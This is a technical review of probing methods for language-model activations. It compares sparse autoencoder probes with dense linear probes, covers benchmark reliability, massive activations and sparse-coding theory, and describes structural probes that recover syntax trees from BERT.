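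The description was too broad. Texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but not what it misses. Someone who relied on the description would have expected the probe to work in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the failures. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest difference of means and had a language model rank their descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. These gains are small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so the main problem was that the relevant latents did not generalise.

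### How a weak baseline misled

Earlier work at Anthropic was more encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, though they called the work preliminary. Their probes used each latent's maximum value over all tokens in the prompt, so they could detect something mentioned anywhere in it. The baseline probes used the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations in the same way.

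Max-pooling both SAE latents and raw activations over tokens was not a fair comparison. A latent is usually zero unless its concept is present, so its maximum shows whether the concept occurred. A coordinate of the residual stream mixes many concepts, so its maximum may come from a token unrelated to the property being probed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling works poorly for raw activations.

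They built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to use. If h_t is the activation at token t, the probe's score is

Σ_t a_t (h_t·v), with a_t = exp(h_t·q) / Σ_s exp(h_s·q)

The probe learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which measures the property at each token. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with h·q equal to 0, 4 and 0, and h·v equal to −1, 3 and −1. The middle token gets about 96% of the weight, so the score is about 2.9, whereas a plain average of h·v would be 0.33. If q is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the score is the plain average, which Kramár and colleagues used as their linear baseline for Gemini.

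Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 randomly chosen datasets, using SAE probes with k = 128:

| SAE probe | Probes on raw activations | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

SAE probes had a 19.6% win rate when they used every token and the baselines used only the last one. The rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, so some of the apparent benefit of latents came from using more of the prompt. The drop corresponds to only six or seven of 60 datasets, but that is more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

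Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but the same problem may affect this result. Their SAE probes pooled latents over several tokens, whereas the baselines used a single token, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out. The SAE probes also reduced each latent to on or off and used all the latents instead of a selection. Kantamneni and colleagues tried on/off latents too and found no significant benefit.

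In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about this explanation. They agree that the choice of baseline matters, but note that both teams tested pooling. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the same model, data, selection of latents and classifier before attributing the whole disagreement to baselines.

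### Harmful requests and lost information

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar negative result in 2025 when they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task with direct practical use. They had expected a probe on a few sparse autoencoder latents to pick up only the most important concepts and so generalise better than a dense probe.

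Their test was deliberately difficult. It used requests from different datasets than the training data and new jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples, and this out-of-distribution test had 3,850.

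Dense linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the new requests and jailbreaks. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on similar test examples, but they were clearly worse on the out-of-distribution test. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on conversations with the model, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

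Smith and colleagues also trained a dense linear probe on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the raw activation h. This probe has as many weights as one trained on h and does not require selecting latents. It was still significantly worse on the out-of-distribution test, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information that choosing better latents could not have recovered.

The result does not show why the SAE lost this information. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a dense probe works by combining many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar findings elsewhere, though it still considers SAEs useful for some purposes.

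### Rakuten's personal-data detector

The most practical evidence in favour of SAE probes is a vendor's account of its own work. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 project for a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. The probes had to learn from synthetic messages, to protect customers' privacy, and work on real ones in English and Japanese.

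Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) uses the latents to classify each token. Rakuten deployed this probe. It had higher recall on real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and its performance fell less between synthetic and real messages.

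On English data alone, SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding at least half of an item counted as success. Using the SAE probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper than asking a large language model to do the same job, but a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

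Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests. The task was to classify single tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The SAE also had only 8 latents per dimension, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and larger SAEs may split concepts into narrower latents that generalise less well.

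These explanations are plausible, but outside researchers can't repeat the test on Rakuten's customer messages. The choice of classifier may also matter, because decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, which suits latents better than coordinates of the residual stream. Goodfire used XGBoost, another tree-based method, for its main raw-activation probe, though only after finding that it did better than logistic regression.

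### Tests where the true features are known

When an SAE probe fails on a real language model, either the SAE missed the concept or the model does not store it as a direction. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ruled out the second explanation by generating artificial activations. They created 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 34 of them. Some features tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

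They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations, since SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They then matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and treated it as a detector for that feature. The best type of SAE reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features.

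This comparison differs slightly from the one Kantamneni and colleagues made. The logistic regression probes were trained on labels, while each latent counted as a detection whenever it was above zero. A probe trained on several latents might have scored higher than 0.88. But the result shows that SAEs can fail to recover features cleanly even when every feature is a direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of this failure to SAEs having too few latents. Such an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by using one latent to represent a mixture of features that often occur together. Raising L0, the number of latents active on each input, increased recall but lowered precision, so adjusting L0 did not solve the problem.

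Hierarchies of concepts cause another problem, called absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a broader concept. If the direction for a "golden retriever" latent already includes the direction for "dog", the SAE can leave its "dog" latent inactive on golden retrievers and use one latent instead of two. A probe on the "dog" latent would then miss them. The encoder also adds errors because it computes all latents in one step instead of searching for the best combination for each activation, as per-input sparse coding does.

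### Partly random autoencoders and noisy benchmarks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much an SAE's scores depend on what it has learned. They trained three types of SAE, each with one part kept at or near random values. They froze the decoder's directions in the first type and the encoder's weights in the second. In the third, they let the decoder's directions change only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

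On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues report a sparse-probing accuracy of 0.69 for partly random SAEs and 0.72 for fully trained ones, against 0.50 for guessing. In one setting that probed only the single best latent, an SAE with a random decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70, and one with a random encoder reached 0.65. They conclude that the number of latents alone can inflate scores, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

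The controls are only partly random. A probe uses only the encoder's output, so an SAE with a random decoder can still learn useful latents for it. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction. The random encoder is the strictest control for probing, and it somewhat reduced accuracy. A good sparse-probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but training does seem to help probing.

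The probing test came from SAEBench, a standard collection of benchmarks for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On the original five-dataset sparse-probing test with one latent, two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between 0.69 and 0.72 would therefore be too small to interpret from one run of each, although Korznikov and colleagues used three training seeds for their main comparison.

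A newer version of the test uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and needs a difference of only 0.004 to tell two SAEs apart. Chanin found it the most reliable of the benchmarks he examined, but it still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants that differed in one setting, each with three seeds. With 16 latents, a different variant performed best for each seed.

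Chanin also tested sparse probing on artificial data with known features. Scores generally rose with SAE quality but reached a ceiling too early. When the probe used 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

These problems matter more for comparing SAEs with each other than for comparing them with raw activations. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The designs may not have improved, or the improvement may have been too small for the test to detect.

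### Massive activations

The language model itself is another source of misleading scores. Many models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction.

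An SAE can then achieve a very low reconstruction error by getting that direction right. Let w be the direction's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of all variance / (1 − w)

If w is 0.99, an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained fails to explain 20% of the other 1%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the fraction w unexplained.

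Massive activations also distort rankings of latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the most affected models, on average, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second SAE trained with a different random seed. Each SAE had used a different group of latents to rebuild the dominant direction.

This confound probably doesn't explain why SAE probes do worse than dense ones. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. The top latents then became much more consistent between runs, but average probing accuracy on four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. They also found little difference between reported and corrected reconstruction errors for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

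### Finding properties that nobody labelled

Unlike supervised probes, SAE latents are learned without labels, so researchers can look for latents that activate differently on two sets of texts and read their descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that latents can be useful for such exploration even if they don't predict a known property any better.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-generated texts this way. One latent separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. AI-generated texts in this dataset more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. Smith and colleagues also used latents to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and removed these differences before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the dense probes might have learned them and generalised less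 well.

Another latent pointed to wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it but were labelled grammatical looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the original label for 25% of them.

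They then tested several classifiers trained on the original labels. On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. But the three had about the same accuracy across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the others on those that CoLA had labelled correctly. The latent was less affected by the wrong labels, but it was no better at judging grammar overall. The correct answers in this test came from language models, which can make mistakes.

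Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary logistic regression to find both problems. Many sentences that it classified as ungrammatical but CoLA labeled grammatical were indeed ungrammatical. When they ran the classifier for AI-generated text on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. But by then they already knew what to look for. A logistic regression also gives only one direction, while latents can reveal several separate differences between two sets of texts. Public databases of latents and their descriptions also make the search faster.

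The automatic descriptions of latents still need checking. One latent detected Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A fair test of SAEs for exploration would give one group latents and another dense probes, with the same datasets and the same amount of time, and count the real flaws each group found.

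## When does a linear probe fail on a concept that is stored linearly?

A linear probe can fail on a linearly stored concept when the directions of other concepts overlap with its direction. The activation may still determine which concepts are present, but only a nonlinear method can identify them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes linear probes unreliable on new combinations of concepts. They see the poor results of SAE probes as a reason to improve sparse methods rather than abandon them.

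### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions:

h = z_1 a_1 + … + z_m a_m

Here a_i is the direction of concept i, and z_i is its strength, which is zero when the concept is absent. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector b_i such that b_i·h is above a threshold exactly when the concept is present.

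The first does not guarantee the second. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and at most one of them is on, always at strength 1. There are four possible activations:

| What is on | Activation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) |
| Concept 1 | (1, 0) |
| Concept 2 | (2, 1) |
| Concept 3 | (2, −1) |

The point for concept 1 lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, because (1, 0) = ½(0, 0) + ¼(2, 1) + ¼(2, −1). Any linear score at (1, 0) is the same weighted average of the scores at those points, so it cannot be higher than all of them. Therefore no line can separate concept 1 from the others, however much training data the probe has. Matching the activation to the nearest direction does identify the concept.

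The probe fails in this example because the directions have different lengths. If all three had length 1, the concept points would lie on a circle, and a line could separate any one of them from the others. The problem would return if the concepts varied in strength or if several could be active at once.

A softmax probe with four labels, one per row of the table, would also solve the example, because it compares several linear scores instead of testing one against a threshold. The approach doesn't scale to many concepts, since the probe needs a label for every combination. With 100 concepts and ten active at a time, there are about 17 trillion combinations.

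### How the number of active concepts matters

A probe's score for concept i is the sum of z_j (b_i·a_j) over all concepts j, where b_i is the probe vector, z_j is how active concept j is, and a_j is its direction. The term for concept i is the signal and the other terms are interference. To keep the interference small, b_i has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, and this becomes harder as more of them are active.

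Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to store m concepts linearly and recover them when at most k are active. A classical result shows that a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions are enough with nonlinear decoding. Linear probes need at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k). Both allow far more concepts than dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed for linear probes grows almost as fast as k².

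For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the two requirements at about 920 dimensions and, for linear probes, 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions falls between them. These figures set the unknown constants to 1 and depend heavily on the number of active concepts. With ten active, the same formulas give about 115 and 500, so 4,096 dimensions would be ample for linear probes. The linear requirement passes 4,096 at about 39 active concepts.

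The linear bound also describes the worst case, since it requires every probe to be right on every possible combination of concepts. Typical interference is much smaller. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and random concept directions of length 1, 100 other active concepts produce interference of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would rarely be wrong, even though some combination would make a probe fail.

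### Inference run afresh for each input

Sparse coding looks for the few concepts that best explain a given activation. Let A be the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the concept directions. For each activation h, sparse coding finds the strengths z that minimise

½‖h − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the strengths. A standard algorithm, iterative shrinkage-thresholding, starts with every strength at zero and repeats three steps:

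1. Compute h − Az, the part of the activation that the current strengths leave unexplained.
2. Change each strength by η times the dot product of its direction with this remainder, where η is a small step size.
3. Move every strength towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross zero.

FISTA, the version that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, adds momentum so that the process converges faster.

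The directions need equal lengths, because otherwise the penalty is lower for answers that use long ones. In the example, concepts 2 and 3 at strength ¼ each also add up to (1, 0). Their strengths sum to ½, so this wrong answer has a lower penalty than concept 1 at strength 1. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) rescales all directions to length 1 to prevent a similar problem in training. In the example, rescaling raises the wrong answer's sum to 1.12 and leaves concept 1 at strength 1, so the right answer has the lower penalty.

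With λ = 0.1, the first pass gives all three concepts a positive strength because their directions are similar to (1, 0). Later passes remove concepts 2 and 3 as concept 1 explains more of the activation. The process ends with concept 1 at a strength of 0.9, which is slightly too low because of the penalty.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a condition under which the answer is right. The restricted isometry property requires that

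(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. The number is 2k because two explanations with k active concepts each can differ in up to 2k places. If δ is below 1, two different explanations can't produce the same activation. If δ is small enough, minimising the L1 norm also finds the right one when there is no noise. Random directions very probably meet the condition once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

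The example shows why sparsity is essential. If at most one concept can be on, (1, 0) has only one explanation. If two can be on, (1, 0) could mean either concept 1 alone or concepts 2 and 3 at strength ¼, and no decoder could distinguish the two.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost when an SAE's one-pass encoder replaces this repeated calculation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal sparse code for every activation.

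In the simplest SAEs, a latent is on exactly when one linear score exceeds a threshold, so a single latent has the same limitation as a linear probe. In the example, no such latent could be on for concept 1 alone. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, could solve the example because it compares latents with each other. But O'Neill and colleagues prove that any SAE with a one-layer encoder has a gap if it must handle every combination of up to K concepts, where K is at least 2.

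They also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and three active concepts. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true concept strengths and the best-matching recovered ones. When all methods had the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and running inference separately for each input scored highest.

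A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help with new combinations. In a test with three concepts and two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE. The SAE recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it mapped every activation from the held-out combination to one of the training combinations.

### A test on new combinations

For their main experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random directions. Each active concept had a random strength between 0 and 1, and the label was whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. Concept 1 occurred only with partners from the first half of the concepts in training, and only with partners from the second half in the test. The training data therefore included every concept, but not the combinations used in the test.

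A linear probe can fail on a new pair of concepts even when there are only three concepts, stored as directions in a plane. Suppose the directions are 120° apart and a_1 is twice as long as the others, so that a_3 = −½a_1 − a_2. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. To classify these pairs perfectly, the probe has to be orthogonal to a_2, so its score for the first pair is z_1. Its score for the new pair, concepts 1 and 3, is z_1 − ½z_3.

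The probe therefore misses every case where z_1 is above 0.5 but below 0.5 + ½z_3, a quarter of all cases. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which matches a general formula in the paper. The AUC would still be 0.96, because the probe mostly ranks the new cases correctly and its main fault is that its threshold is now too high.

The main comparison separated the dictionary from the method of inference:

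| Method | Source of the directions | How it finds the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true directions | FISTA on each input |
| Dictionary learning | Learned by alternating between strengths and directions | FISTA on each input |
| SAE | Learned together with the encoder | One pass through the encoder |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | Taken from a trained SAE | FISTA on each input |
| Linear baseline | None | Linear regression trained on the true strengths |

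Each method's output then went to the same type of logistic classifier. With ten active concepts, the oracle was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, dictionary learning reached 92% and the linear baseline 83%, but with more concepts, dictionary learning fell behind. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear baseline at any size.

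More training data helped dictionary learning but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning needed about 1,000 examples to reach 88% on new combinations, compared with 68% for the linear baseline. Every type of SAE did worse than the linear baseline, even with 100,000 examples.

Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA barely improved recovery in most cases. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for dictionary learning where it worked. In the later version of their paper, which carries a corrigendum, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the SAE's dictionary, whose directions are often wrong. In the conference proceedings abstract, they instead blame the encoder and report that per-input inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The corrigendum lists only presentational changes to one table,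 not this change of conclusion.

The encoder can matter even when the dictionary is good. With 100 concepts, the TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA with these directions started at an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK SAE's own encoder reached an MCC of only about 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, also with 100 concepts. With 5,000 concepts, neither SAEs nor dictionary learning found the right directions.

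### What the result depends on

The oracle shows that the problem can be solved if the dictionary is known, but nobody knows the dictionary of a language model. Dictionary learning failed at 5,000 concepts, and a language model probably stores far more. The experiments therefore support the claim that linear probes can fail, but they don't yet offer a better method at a realistic scale.

The artificial data are also hard for linear probes. With ten active concepts in 47 dimensions, the rough measure of interference used above is √(10/47) = 0.46, compared with 0.16 for 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. A model with 4,096 dimensions would need about 870 active concepts to reach 0.46. The label is hard to predict too, because many concept strengths lie close to 0.5, whereas most probes only have to detect whether a concept is present.

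On real activations, the differences were small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained logistic classifiers for eight text-classification tasks and report these average accuracies:

| Model | Dictionary learning | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight tasks and raw activations on six, but its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 points. For Pythia, the researchers used only 50,000 training tokens, so the SAE may have been a weak baseline. These tests also didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. The central claim therefore remains untested on language models. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes for harmful requests that were almost perfect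 on new jailbreaks. This is some evidence that linear probes can handle unfamiliar inputs, but that test didn't isolate new combinations either.

### Are real activations sparse enough?

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate how many concepts are active at once in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They applied sparse coding and divided the sum of the concepts' strengths by the largest strength, with an added penalty for reconstruction error. On artificial data, this measure was close to the true number of active concepts for values below about 20.

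By this measure, the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models were much sparser than random Gaussian data. All layers of four BERT models were also sparse, especially the first and last. This is evidence that activations have sparse structure, but it doesn't establish the k that compressed sensing requires. The measure levels off above 20, so it can't distinguish 40 active concepts from 100. It also gives little weight to weak concepts, so five concepts at strength 1 and fifty at 0.1 would score about 10, though 55 are active.

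More recent evidence is indirect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, SAEs of different sizes should find many of the same directions. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while a baseline using principal components usually shared none. These results fit the theory, but they don't measure how many concepts are active, and the hidden layers of text-generating models may behave differently.

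O'Neill and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Small allow a rough check. They learned 16,896 directions for activations with 768 dimensions. Their SAE used about 36 latents per activation. At that sparsity, the earlier formulas require about 220 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 2,200 for linear probes. GPT-2's 768 dimensions fall between the two, so linear probes could fail on some combinations. Sparse coding used only about 19 directions per activation, which lowers the linear requirement to about 800, close to the actual 768. Both counts depend on the chosen sparsity penalty, and the sparse-coding count omits very small strengths.

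## How can a probe recover a tree or a graph?

A probe can recover a tree by predicting how far apart its nodes are. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed the structural probe, which reads a syntax tree from the distances between linearly transformed activations. They used it to recover dependency trees from ELMo and BERT with reasonable success. Later researchers have changed the probe's loss, tested it on nonsense sentences and extended the idea to graphs of reasoning steps.

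The structural probe makes one prediction for each pair of words in a sentence and builds the tree from those predictions. Giving every possible tree its own label would not work, because a sentence of n words has n^(n−2) possible trees, even ignoring the direction and type of each link. There are 1,296 trees for six words and 100 million for ten.

### Turning activations into distances

The dependency tree of "the actor will see the chef" links "see" to "actor", "will" and "chef", and each "the" to its noun. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. From the first "the", it is one step to "actor", two to "see", three to "chef" and four to the second "the". These are the distances for all 15 pairs:

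| | actor | will | see | the (second) | chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (first) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| actor | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| will | | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| see | | | | 2 | 1 |
| the (second) | | | | | 1 |

"Actor" and "will" are next to each other in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree, so a probe cannot get the tree distances right by counting words.

The probe learns a matrix B and predicts the distance between words i and j as

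d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are their activations. If Δ(i, j) is the true number of steps, the loss for a sentence of n words is

(1/n²) Σ |Δ(i, j) − d(i, j)|

summed over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating the training. The matrix is the only thing the probe learns. With 64 rows, a common choice, and BERT-base's 768 dimensions, it has 49,152 weights.

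Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also note a geometric reason in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, when discussing later work. In the example, "actor", "will" and "chef" are each one step from "see" and two steps from each other. With unsquared distances, "see" would have to lie halfway between "actor" and "will", and halfway between "actor" and "chef". "Will" and "chef" would then be the same point, although they should be two steps apart.

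Squared distances avoid this problem. We can put "see" at the origin, give each link a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the vectors on its path from "see". The first "the" is then at e₁ + e₂ and the second at e₃ + e₄, so the squared distance between them is exactly 4. In any tree, the squared distance between two words placed this way equals the number of links between them. This uses one dimension per link, so 64 rows are enough for a sentence of 65 words.

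### Building and scoring the tree

If the predicted distances were perfect, researchers could link every pair of words at distance 1. Since they are not, researchers use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the words. They can find it by going through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest, adding each link unless it would close a loop. The resulting tree depends only on the order of the distances.

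The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct links that appear in the predicted tree. Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 0.9 between "actor" and "will", 1.0 between "will" and "see", and 1.3 between "actor" and "see", and gets the other three links right. The tree links the first two pairs but leaves out the link between "actor" and "see", because it would close a loop. The predicted tree therefore has four of the five correct links, and the UUAS is 80%.

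A UUAS of 60% may mean very little, because linking every word to the next one gives three of the five correct links in this sentence without using a language model. The score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

Hewitt and Manning introduced a second score, distance Spearman (DSpr). It is the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, including pairs with no direct link. The two scores can rank probes differently.

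### The same matrix with a different loss

Hall Maudslay and colleagues questioned whether probing for syntax needed a new method at all, since researchers had been building parsers for decades. They kept the structural probe's distance function and number of weights, but trained the matrix with the loss of a structured perceptron, an established kind of parser:

loss = total length of the correct tree − total length of the minimum spanning tree

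Both lengths come from the current predictions. In the example above, suppose the other three links each have a predicted distance of 1.0. The correct tree then has a length of 5.3 and the minimum spanning tree has a length of 4.9, so the loss is 0.4. Training will shorten the distance between "actor" and "see" and lengthen the one between "actor" and "will". Once the two trees match, the loss is zero, even if the other distances are wrong. The structural probe has to fit all 15 distances, while the parser only needs directly linked words to be near each other and other words to be further apart.

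Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser with the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had a higher DSpr in all nine. But when they recalculated the distances by counting steps in each method's predicted tree, the difference in DSpr almost disappeared, with the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

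As one would expect, each method did best on the score closest to its training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because it is better understood, and argue that anyone who proposes a new score should show why it is useful. The choice should also depend on the claim. UUAS suits claims about which words a representation links, while DSpr suits claims that distances across the whole sentence follow the tree.

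One reviewer objected that a loss built around trees makes it impossible to tell whether the probe found trees in the activations by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply, fairly, that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. The two losses give UUAS scores 11 points apart with the same activations and the same number of weights, so UUAS does not directly measure how much syntax a model represents.

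The kernel version of the structural probe is further evidence of this. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

which comes from the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard way to make a linear method nonlinear. This adds no weights to the matrix. Combined with regularisation, it gave these results on the last layer of multilingual BERT:

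| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

UUAS rose significantly in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least some of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention, which also takes the exponential of a similarity between two transformed vectors. The two formulas are equal up to a constant factor if the transformed vectors all have length 1 and attention uses the same matrix for both words, which it normally doesn't.

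The conclusion about nonlinear encoding does not follow from these scores. The RBF distance always rises when the linear distance rises, so for any given matrix B, both versions rank the pairs of words in the same order and produce the same tree, UUAS and DSpr. A linear probe with the RBF probe's learned matrix would match its scores exactly. The RBF version must have scored higher because training led to a different matrix.

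White and colleagues describe a likely reason. The RBF distance cannot exceed 2 and barely changes once two words are far apart, so training concentrates on nearby pairs. This helps UUAS, which depends on direct links, and can hurt DSpr, which counts all pairs. The parser's loss has a similar effect. Both studies suggest that the original loss gives distant pairs too much weight if the aim is to recover the links.

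### Direction and type of relation

The structural probe cannot distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", because the tree links "see" to both "actor" and "chef" in each sentence. Hewitt and Manning's method includes a second probe for each word's depth, or number of steps from the root, which can identify the head of a link. But "actor" and "chef" are both one step below "see", so depth does not distinguish the two sentences either. Distinguishing them requires a tree with labels for subject and object.

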